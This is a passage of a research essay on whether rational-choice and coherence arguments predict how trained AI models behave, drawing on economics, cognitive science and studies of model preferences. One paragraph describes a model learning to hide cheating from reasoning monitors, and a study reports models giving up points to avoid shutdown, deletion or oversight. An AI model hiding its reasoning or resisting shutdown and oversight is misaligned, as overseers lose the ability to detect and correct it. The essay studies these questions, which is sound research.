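Total demand for grain equals the amount available at any price. Both people are rational, but their rationality doesn't let us predict what grain will cost. If the weaver instead wants two units of cloth with each unit of grain, total demand for grain rises from about 8.3 to about 9.2 when its price goes from 1 to 2. The higher price makes the farmer richer, so he eats more of his own grain.

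A crowd of farmers and weavers who chose at random would be easier to predict. The average farmer would keep 5 units of grain at any price, and the average weaver would buy 5/p units at price p. Each farmer-weaver pair's average demand for grain would fall from 10 units to 7.5 as the price rose from 1 to 2, and demand would equal supply only at a price of 1.

Excess demand is the amount of a good that people want at given prices minus the amount available. In *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972), Sonnenschein proved that, within a range of prices, a market of rational consumers can have an excess demand curve that follows any polynomial. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) traces how economists moved from asking which demand curves a single rational consumer could have to asking the same about whole markets. By 1974 Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu had shown that individual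 rationality guarantees little about a market's excess demand beyond three properties: it has no sudden jumps, it stays the same if all prices double, and its total value across all goods is zero, because people spend what they earn.

To prove these theorems, an economist can give the imaginary consumers whatever tastes and possessions produce the desired curve. Real markets may be much better behaved, but we would have to learn that from facts about how people's tastes and incomes vary, because individual rationality doesn't guarantee it.

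### Traders with no strategy

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a course on program trading that Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Twelve students traded in a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. The six buyers knew only what each unit was worth to them, and the six sellers knew only what each unit would cost them. Theory predicted a price between 82 and 86, where supply equals demand, and prices soon settled there.

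The students then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with how the students had traded, but prices ended up in the same range. Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode then wrote a strategy with one line of code. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and 200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and the unit's value to them. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory and learned nothing, yet prices approached the predicted range. The market also achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, close to what it had achieved with the students. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for one.

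Gode and Sunder (1993) used five patterns of supply and demand in their published experiments. They also tested random traders who could make a loss because they chose any price from 1 to 200. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that prices in markets with these traders did not converge and that efficiency was 90% or less. Efficiency is the actual gains from trade as a share of the possible gains, where the gain from each trade is the unit's value to the buyer minus its cost to the seller.

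A simpler auction helps explain why random bids do so well. Suppose one unit is for sale and costs the seller nothing. One buyer values it at 1, and a very large number of others value it at β, which is less than 1. Everyone bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bid wins. With so many rivals, the highest rival bid will be almost exactly β, so the first buyer wins only by bidding more than β, which has probability 1 − β. The gain is 1 if the first buyer wins and β if a rival does:

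expected efficiency = (1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²

Efficiency is 91% when β is 0.1, because the rivals seldom win, and also when β is 0.9, because little is lost when they do. It is lowest, at 75%, when β is 0.5. This balance comes from the rules that bids are binding and the highest one wins, and from the buyers' refusal to pay more than the unit is worth to them. Nobody in the auction thinks about it. Sunder reports that the minimum rises to 81% when sellers also name prices.

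The 1993 result also depended on resampling, a rule that let traders keep drawing new random prices and that received little attention at the time. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, without this rule, refusing losses is no longer enough to make a market efficient, and traders who learn do much better than random ones. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication that also depended on an unnoticed assumption about the trading rules.

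*Zero is Not Enough*, by Cliff and Bruten, showed that the prediction about prices holds in fewer markets than the one about efficiency. When supply and demand are not roughly symmetrical, random traders' average price can be far from the theoretical price, by an amount that can be calculated in advance. For example, suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values the good at 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. In theory, competing sellers undercut one another until the price is 50. Random traders will make deals anywhere between 50 and 100, so their average price stays above 50. But each trade produces a gain of 50 whatever the price, so the market is fully efficient as long as every buyer finds a seller.

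Cliff and Bruten then gave each trader a target profit margin, which the trader adjusted after seeing other traders' offers. Ladley reports that these slightly smarter traders matched human markets across a wider range of conditions. Random traders may also not last long against competitors who can learn. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to find more profitable strategies in markets of zero-intelligence traders. An intelligent trader can therefore take a larger share of the gains even where the auction's rules can make the market efficient without intelligent traders.

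### Biases that experience removes

Markets can also change the people in them. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because you own it. Researchers can test for it by giving each person one of two items at random and offering to swap it for the other. If owning an item didn't affect how much people liked it, about half would want to swap, but usually far fewer do.

List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied the effect in two real marketplaces and found that it weakened as people gained trading experience. Those who showed no significant bias made six or more trades a month, typically over several years. List also tested whether people without the bias were simply more likely to become frequent traders, and found that experience itself played a significant role.

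Engelmann and Hollard (2010) suggest in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* that people keep what they have mainly because they are unsure about trading, and less because they are unsure which item they prefer. If so, experienced traders may have learned that trading is safe without becoming more consistent in other choices. List had already found that professional sports card dealers could still value a small set of cards above a larger set that contained it.

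Market pressure removed a bias in people who often faced that pressure, in the kind of choice where they faced it. Similarly, whether training removes a network's inconsistent preferences depends on how often those preferences lower its score.

### When a new policy breaks an old pattern

In 1976 Robert Lucas criticized economists who used patterns in past data to forecast the effects of new policies. People make decisions partly by anticipating what the government will do, so a new policy can change the behaviour that produced those patterns. One of his examples was the relationship between inflation and unemployment, which many economists had treated as a trade-off that governments could exploit.

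A simplified version shows how the forecast goes wrong. Suppose unemployment falls below 5% only when inflation is higher than people expect:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation has varied around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment will find that the data fit a simple line:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

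The government concludes from this line that inflation of 6% would reduce unemployment to 3%. It adopts the policy, people come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5%. The line was accurate only while expectations stayed at 2%. In Woodward's terms, expected inflation had looked conditionally irrelevant to unemployment only because it had not changed.

The forecast would fail even if people weren't very rational. If everyone expected last year's inflation to continue, unemployment would fall to 3% for one year and then go back to 5%. To predict how long unemployment stays lower, we have to know how people form their expectations. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* proposed a way to simulate a new policy in an existing model while letting expectations respond, assuming that people form them rationally. Keynesian economists were more willing to accept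 the logic than to accept that it explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

Some patterns still hold when policy changes. In Becker's example, a tax that doubled the price would still halve average purchases, because consumers would still choose at random within their budgets. Before relying on a pattern under a new policy, we need to check whether the policy changes whatever produced it.

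The same problem arises when developers change how they train a network. Suppose they notice that a model mentions cheating in its written reasoning whenever it is about to cheat, and they start penalizing such reasoning. The model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Its reasoning would then no longer reliably reveal cheating, even though it did under the old training.

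## How did earlier arguments from cognitive science about neural networks fare?

Decades before the current arguments about AI agents, philosophers and linguists used general claims about minds to predict the limits of neural networks. Researchers have since tested some of those predictions by training networks.

### Systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), started from the observation that human abilities come in clusters. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. A tourist who has memorized one sentence from a phrase book, by contrast, may have no idea how to say anything else. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this clustering systematicity. They explained it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, consist of reusable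 parts that the mind combines according to rules, and they called systems that work this way classical.

In the simple networks Fodor and Pylyshyn considered, one unit might stand for the whole thought that John loves the girl, and another for the thought that the girl loves John. Nothing about such a network requires it to have both units. They accepted that somebody could build a network with both, but asked what would ensure that every mind turned out that way. The only mechanism they knew of was a classical one. In their view, a network could run a classical system, as a computer chip can, but then it would only be an implementation, and psychologists could ignore it.

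Paul Smolensky replied that they had overlooked representations spread over many units. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), had described how a network can combine parts without giving each thought its own unit. For illustration, let each person and each role be a pair of numbers:

John = (1, 2)  Mary = (3, 1)

lover = (1, 1)  loved = (1, −1)

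To make John the lover, the network multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives (1, 1, 2, 2). Making Mary the loved one gives (3, −3, 1, −1). The thought that John loves Mary is the sum:

(1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 1, −1) = (4, −2, 3, 1)

"Mary loves John" comes out as (4, 2, 3, −1). None of the four units stands for John or for Mary, but the network can still work out who the lover is in the first thought. It multiplies each half of the list by the lover's numbers, adds the results and divides by 2:

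((4 − 2)/2, (3 + 1)/2) = (1, 2), which is John

If a network that uses this method can represent one of the two thoughts, it can always represent the other. Chater and Oaksford (1990) likewise pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that many researchers had already tried to build structured representations in networks.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning. Everyone agrees that a network can run a classical system and that such a network would have structured thoughts. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about units makes no exception for these networks, so if it were sound, it would rule them out too. Chalmers traced the mistake to their assumption that a concept always stays on the same units.

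These replies established that networks can have structured representations, but did not explain what would ensure that they do. Smolensky chose the multiplication himself, whereas a network that starts with random parameters may learn something quite different.

McGrath and Russin object to the other half of the dilemma, the dismissal of networks as "mere" implementations. In the strict sense, an implementation only carries out steps that somebody has fully specified in advance, so we can't learn anything new about those steps from it. Psychologists usually use the word more loosely. They might say that a network implements sentence structure if what it does roughly fits the description, even if the details surprise them. McGrath and Russin think that Fodor and Pylyshyn used the loose sense to classify networks as implementations and the strict sense to dismiss them. They accept one part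 of the objection, that if a network succeeds because it has learned sentence structure, its success is no reason to abandon theories of sentence structure, as some enthusiasts for networks wanted to do. But linguists may still have to revise those theories after they examine what the network learned.

### Teaching a network to jump

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether ordinary training makes networks systematic. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that each have one correct sequence of actions, such as JUMP JUMP for "jump twice". They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation.

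After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. With training on only 4% of the commands, accuracy was still about 93%. The researchers then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on the other verbs in all their combinations. Someone who understands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new combinations with "jump" right.

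When they repeated the test with "turn left", the best network scored 90.3%. Commands such as "walk left" also involve turning left, so the networks had seen that action in many contexts. More varied examples also improved accuracy on "jump", which rose to 38.3% when training included 8 combinations with "jump" and to 88.4% with 32. But even a successful network could have the kind of gaps Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

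Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a small standard transformer but changed how they trained it. They gave it 100,000 puzzles. Each puzzle had its own rules for interpreting a few made-up words, and included some worked examples and questions that combined the words in new ways. Because the words meant something different in each puzzle, the network could not do well by memorizing them and had to learn how to combine whatever the examples showed. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network learns how to learn.

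On a new puzzle, 25 people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network did so 82.4% of the time. This close match is partly a result of the training, since the researchers had included human-like mistakes at about the human rate. The results on SCAN are stronger evidence. There the researchers made new puzzles by shuffling the meanings of the words:

| Test | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Transformer with meta-learning, 2023 |
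|---|---|---|
| Random selection of commands | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" in new combinations | 1.2% | 99.78% |
| Longer sequences than in training | 20.8% | 0% |

Without meta-learning, the same transformer got 0.73% of the "jump" combinations right. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that a network's design does not ensure systematicity, but wrong that only a classical design could supply it, because a suitable training process can too. In the terms used earlier, they treated systematicity as evidence for a mechanism claim, and a selection claim could also explain it. But the selection worked only for the kind of recombination that the network had practised. The network still failed every time on longer sequences, and on new sentence structures in COGS, a similar test.

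### Results since 2023

In the COGS test, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. When researchers introduced the test in 2020, transformers got 96–99% right on sentences like those in training but only 16–35% on new combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised accuracy on new combinations from 35% to 81%, largely by changing basic settings such as when to stop training. Much of the original failure therefore came from these settings rather than from a limit of transformers.

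Progress on the hardest parts of these tests has been slower. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that transformers trained with meta-learning score above 70% on them. Other methods score nearly 100%, but they need either extra training data made for the purpose or special designs that nobody has shown to work on larger problems.

Networks that process images have similar trouble. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy fell by 27–95% when the networks had to recognize feature combinations missing from their training data. Adding more images of the combinations already in that data was not enough, but training on a wider variety of combinations helped, as it had with "jump".

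Most of these experiments train small networks from scratch on narrow data, so they are a poor guide to what the largest language models can do. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that even GPT-4 seemed to have some difficulty with systematicity, but that model is now several generations old. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) separates systematic behaviour from systematic representations. High scores would not fully settle the original dispute, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion was about representations. Researchers have to look inside a network that passes the "jump" test to find out whether it stores "jump" as a reusable part.

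### Languages that people could not learn

Some linguists made nearly the opposite complaint, that networks can learn too much. Noam Chomsky has long argued that children learn languages quickly because the human mind is prepared for only certain kinds of rules. Grammatical rules refer to phrases, for example, and no known language has a rule that puts a verb's ending four words after the verb. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible." He concluded that if the models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, linguists can learn nothing about human language from them.

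Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, and in others they reversed all or part of it. They also replaced verb endings with a separate marker, here written P for plural. The version closest to English puts the marker right after the verb, and a counting version puts it four words later:

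They clean P his very messy books.

They clean his very messy books P.

The researchers trained five models on each language and measured how well they predicted new sentences. Models trained on randomly shuffled sentences did worst. Sentences shuffled by a fixed rule were somewhat easier to learn, and those shuffled only within groups of three words were easier still. Models trained on ordinary English always did best. But reversed sentences were much closer to English in difficulty, and the counting rule made very little difference to the overall score. The researchers also looked at the marker alone and found that the models learned to predict it four words after the verb, though with lower probability than right after it.

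Kallini and colleagues suggest that the models favour languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together. This would explain most of the ranking, because shuffling a whole sentence separates such words, while reversing it leaves them as close as before. The models could also count tokens, the pieces into which developers split text, more easily than words. People probably don't process language in such pieces, so this preference looks like what Block would call a quirk of a particular realizer.

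*Anything Goes?* (2025) reproduced the exact ranking of the shuffled languages with a tenth of the training data. The ranking holds up less well outside English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the same method to several languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones. Models often learned the impossible version more easily. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) adds that the languages models have difficulty learning are more complex or more random than English, so the difficulty is not evidence of a human-like preference.

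*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a much larger gap for reversed sentences than Kallini and colleagues had. The final error was 0.83 for natural language, 1.81 for the reversed version and 1.63 for a version with an artificial negation rule. But the study trained only one model on each version, so it cannot show how much the error would vary between runs.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects to the choice of languages. Chomsky claims that human rules depend on phrases and impossible ones on counting. But in the marker experiment, the rule that resembles English just puts the marker next to the verb, which a model can do without learning anything about phrases. A better experiment would compare a marker that always comes four words after the verb with one that comes after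 the next phrase, however long that phrase is.

Models learn some impossible languages much less well than English, which refutes the absolute form of Chomsky's claim. A narrower claim survives, that models do not separate possible from impossible languages in the same way people do. Chomsky was right that nobody had built human grammar into these models, but a learner with no built-in grammar can still have an inductive bias. The models' bias seems to come from the task of predicting the next word.

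### Predicting behaviour from the task

In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), the psychologist John Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis. A researcher specifies what people are trying to achieve and what their environment is like, works out the best behaviour, and checks whether people behave that way. The method assumes as little as possible about the mind's mechanisms, so it is close to a psychological version of the phenotypic gambit.

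Its best-known success is an explanation of forgetting. Searching memory takes time, so a well-designed memory would keep the information it is most likely to need within easy reach. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler measured how this likelihood changes in real environments, including the headlines of the *New York Times*. The longer a word had been absent from the headlines, the lower the odds that it would appear on a given day. The odds roughly followed a power function, where t is the time since the word last appeared:

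odds ∝ t^(−d)

If d were 0.5, the odds would halve between day 1 and day 4, and then take until day 16 to halve again. People's memories fade in a similar way, quickly at first and then more slowly. Forgetting may therefore be a good fit to the world, even though it looks like a defect. The explanation is convincing because Anderson and Schooler measured the environment separately from the behaviour they wanted to explain.

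In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that many later models lacked this kind of support. Researchers would show that people's behaviour was optimal under certain assumptions about the environment, often without checking whether those assumptions were true. Almost any behaviour is optimal for some environment, so a good fit may be weak evidence for a model. Gould and Lewontin had made a similar complaint about biologists. Jones and Love also thought rational models should account for what psychologists know about memory, attention and the brain.

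Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, meets part of this criticism by including the cost of thinking. Suppose someone starts with a guess that is wrong by 40, each correction halves the error, and each correction costs as much as an error of 3:

| Corrections | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
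| 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 |

Stopping after three corrections is best, even though the answer is still too close to the first guess. Psychologists call this bias anchoring and had usually treated it as irrational. If the penalty for each correction is 8 instead, it is best to stop after two, which leaves an error of 10. Lieder and colleagues tested this prediction in 2018 and found that people did correct their guesses less when the penalty for taking time was higher. But to make such predictions, researchers need to know which steps the mind can take and the penalty for each, so they can no longer ignore mechanisms. If they choose the penalties to fit the behaviour, Jones and Love's objection applies again.

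Researchers who predict a language model's behaviour from its training objective are using a form of rational analysis. But the "jump" experiment shows that a network's objective and training data may be a poor guide to what it will do in new situations. The networks got more than 95% of their training commands right, and a network that could follow "jump twice" would have scored no better on those commands than one that couldn't. Someone who knew only the task and the score could not have predicted which kind of network training would produce.

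## Do theorems about rational choice tell us how trained models behave?

Theorems about rational choice apply to any agent with sufficiently consistent preferences, however it was produced. They may therefore seem a better guide to a network's behaviour if its task and score are a poor one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s.

### The axioms

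The theorem concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a quince. There are four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
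3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, when both lotteries otherwise give the same thing.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility u, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

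EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears and pears to quinces. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set the utility of an apple at 10 and that of a quince at 0. To find the utility of a pear, we offer the agent a choice between a pear and a lottery over the other two fruits, and raise the chance of the apple until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 60%, the utility of a pear is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. We can then predict that the agent will trade a pear for a lottery with a 70% chance of an apple, but not for one with a 50% chance.

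People often violate independence. In the Allais paradox, many prefer a certain 1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. No utility function fits both preferences, because if we set the utility of nothing at 0, the first requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

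### Money pumps

The theorem is a mathematical claim, so we can't learn from it whether a real system satisfies the axioms. To argue that advanced AI will satisfy them, people usually point to the losing trades that an inconsistent agent accepts, which are called money pumps. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a version with fruit. The agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. Suppose it starts with an apple and 10 coins, and will pay 1 coin to swap its fruit for one it prefers:

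| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Coins afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 10 |
| Apple for quince | Quince | 9 |
| Quince for pear | Pear | 8 |
| Pear for apple | Apple | 7 |

The agent has an apple again but is 3 coins poorer, and it would accept the same three trades again.

Being open to such losses doesn't by itself change an agent. According to AI Impacts, for the agent to reform, it must also be able to detect the cycle and alter its own preferences, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, and it must treat them as a reason to become consistent. Its developers could also make the change if they noticed the waste, but there is no waste if nobody ever offers the agent these trades.

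### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximizes expected utility, as long as we may choose what the utility function is about. For example, a robot might follow a fixed list of three moves: left, right, right. We can define a utility function over whole histories that gives 1 point for each move that matches the list. The robot's history scores 3 and the other seven score 2 or less, so the robot maximizes this function perfectly, even if someone made the list by tossing a coin.

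The fruit trader's choices can be defended in the same way. It may have wanted exactly that sequence of swaps and thought it worth 3 coins. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that people do this all the time. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started, but the airline hasn't tricked them.

If we assume that only the agent's final fruit and coins matter, and that it wants more coins, the three trades are clearly a mistake. But the theorem doesn't include that restriction, so we need a separate reason to believe that a system cares about outcomes of this kind.

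Defenders of the original argument reply that RL usually scores a model on later results, so a model that kept returning to where it started would score worse, and training would remove that tendency. This is a good answer, but it relies on a claim about what training selects for that the theorem does not support. Training can only remove the inconsistencies that lower the score, much as experience rid List's card dealers of one bias but not another.

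### Does coherence push agents toward goals?

Richard Ngo concluded from Shah's objection that having goals does not mean maximizing utility in a sense that every behaviour satisfies. He compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and something like them might help doctors decide which patient to treat first. But someone who designed an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work. Ngo thinks people who use utility to reason about AI design make a similar mistake.

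Grace agrees that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but argues that coherence is still relevant because it can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also thinks that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not only on what an observer could read into its behaviour. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but we would expect the second one to drive off eventually.

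Her other example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. If the program wants to save money and get a good membership, but weighs these aims differently in each decision, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to leave an agent's aims roughly the same and help it pursue them more effectively by wasting less. Pressure to change could come from the agent itself, the process that creates it, or competition with more coherent agents. She does not know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still make the inconsistent choices described in the Allais paradox.

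Ngo replied that Grace had not explained what the inner preferences are. When she tries to define them, she refers to the system's tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes, which is still a description of behaviour. Shah accepted that a force of the kind Grace describes may exist, but only on systems that already have goals to some degree. He doubted whether intelligence alone would give a system goals to that degree.

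Grace's distinction between the two cars seems sound, and Ngo mainly complains that nobody had shown how to look inside the car. The claim that a network contains conflicting preferences is about its mechanism, so researchers need evidence from its internal states to establish it.

### Agents that decline to compare

An agent that has to choose between two options can pick one without preferring it or being indifferent, so having to choose doesn't make its preferences complete. Suppose someone has no preference between a job as a teacher and a job as a nurse. If they were indifferent, slightly higher pay for the teaching job would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent this gap because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

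A money pump can exploit gaps too. The person swaps the teaching job for the nursing job, then swaps the nursing job for the same teaching job with 1 less pay. They don't mind either swap, but they have lost 1 for nothing. Unlike the fruit trader, though, they never had to make the losing trade, because they had no preference for it. They can protect themselves by following the rule of never taking an option they like less than one they have already turned down. After giving up the better-paid teaching job, they would refuse the worse-paid one and stay in nursing. If they know what trades are coming and their actual preferences are transitive, this rule protects them against every money pump for completeness without making them act against any preference.

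In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, including completeness, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness. He also holds that a rational choice should depend only on the options still open, which would exclude the protective rule. Even if he is right about rationality, a trained model need not choose that way. A language model can easily take account of an offer it declined earlier in a conversation, because the earlier text is part of its input.

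No theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to be safe from needless losses. Shah has given a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump has transitive preferences, but the proof assumes that the agent can put a price on every swap, which means its preferences are already complete. The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded that the argument that AI will maximize expected utility because it will avoid exploitation fails.

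### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

The theorems don't settle whether trained models are coherent, so researchers have tried to measure their coherence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They asked each question several times in both orders to estimate how likely the model was to prefer one outcome over the other.

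The researchers then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. They treated the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. The model should choose x about 84% of the time if x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, and half the time if the averages are equal.

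Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle like the fruit trader's, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with a future election.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Simple formulas applied to the models' internal activity predicted the fitted utilities, and predicted them better in larger models. These results give some support to Yudkowsky's prediction that large networks will assign weights to outcomes. They don't show that the networks multiply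 those weights by probabilities when they decide what to do.

Another of their results fits less well with the idea that larger models become more rational. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, and found that larger models' answers increasingly followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. Someone who always discounts in this way will change their mind as time passes. For illustration, let the value of a sum fall to 1/(1 + 0.2t) of its size when it is t months away:

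| | $1,000 in month 12 | $1,200 in month 15 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value today | 294 | 300 | $1,200 |
| Value in month 12 | 1,000 | 750 | $1,000 |

A trader could profit from this person by selling them the later payment today and buying it back in a year. Under exponential discounting, each month's delay cuts the value by the same percentage, so the preference would never reverse.

### Do the fitted values carry over to new choices?

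A model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer the first if it gets better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models do this, using statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set. For each statement they wrote three weaker and three stronger versions, forming a ladder of seven steps. They discarded ladders whose order was unclear, which left 100. Models then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, repeating each comparison 20 times.

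Suppose each step of a ladder describes a programme that saves more species than the last, and the unrelated statement promises free entry to museums. A coherent model should choose the programme at least as often at each step as at the one before. It would pass if it chose the programme 10%, 25%, 40%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 95% of the time. If the fifth figure were 55%, below the fourth, it would fail the whole test.

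On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of these tests, with scores from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models chose the stronger one about 97% of the time. So a model could rank the stronger programme above the weaker one, but choose the stronger programme over free museum entry less often than it chose the weaker one over free museum entry.

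The test is harsh because a single small drop in six steps counts as failure. If drops occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about 8% of steps went the wrong way. But a model that gives the same answer at every step also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of comparisons with a clear upward trend (58%), so some of its success may come from answers that hardly changed from step to step.

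Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether some of a model's choices could predict others. They fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time. With the steps shuffled, this fell to about 66%. The fitted values therefore generalize in their overall direction, but not reliably from one step to the next.

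The study doesn't support the claim that coherence grows with size. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle model did best:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering made more difference to these models' scores than size did, although it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Scores also varied by subject, and models that answered without reasoning passed 68% of tests about life and species but 38% of those about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text.

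In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for coherence in choices that would affect the model itself. They told eight models to score as many points as possible by picking 1, 2 or 3. Picking 3 earned the most points but carried a penalty, such as a period of shutdown or a chance of deletion, set at a level from 0 to 10. In three other versions, the penalty was less computing power, restricted abilities or human oversight. In a fourth, picking 2 earned free time. They collected 50 answers at each level.

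Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, only 5 showed what the researchers considered a coherent trade-off, in which the model changed its choice smoothly or at a clear threshold. Another 17 showed weak or unstable trade-offs, and 26 showed none. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave up points to avoid deletion once the chance of deletion reached about 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 did so at the lowest nonzero chance, but ignored all other penalties.

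The 26 cases without a trade-off are weak evidence of incoherence, because a model that always picks 3 is following its instructions, and its choices fit a utility function that counts only points. The unstable cases are more informative, as is a further test in which Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that this was the final round. A model that avoided penalties only to protect its future score should then have stopped avoiding them. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o became less sensitive to losing computing power, as expected, but more sensitive to oversight, so a single plan to protect future points can't explain its choices.

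### Consistent and random errors

If a capable AI system pursued a goal its developers didn't intend, its failures should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of current models' mistakes. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

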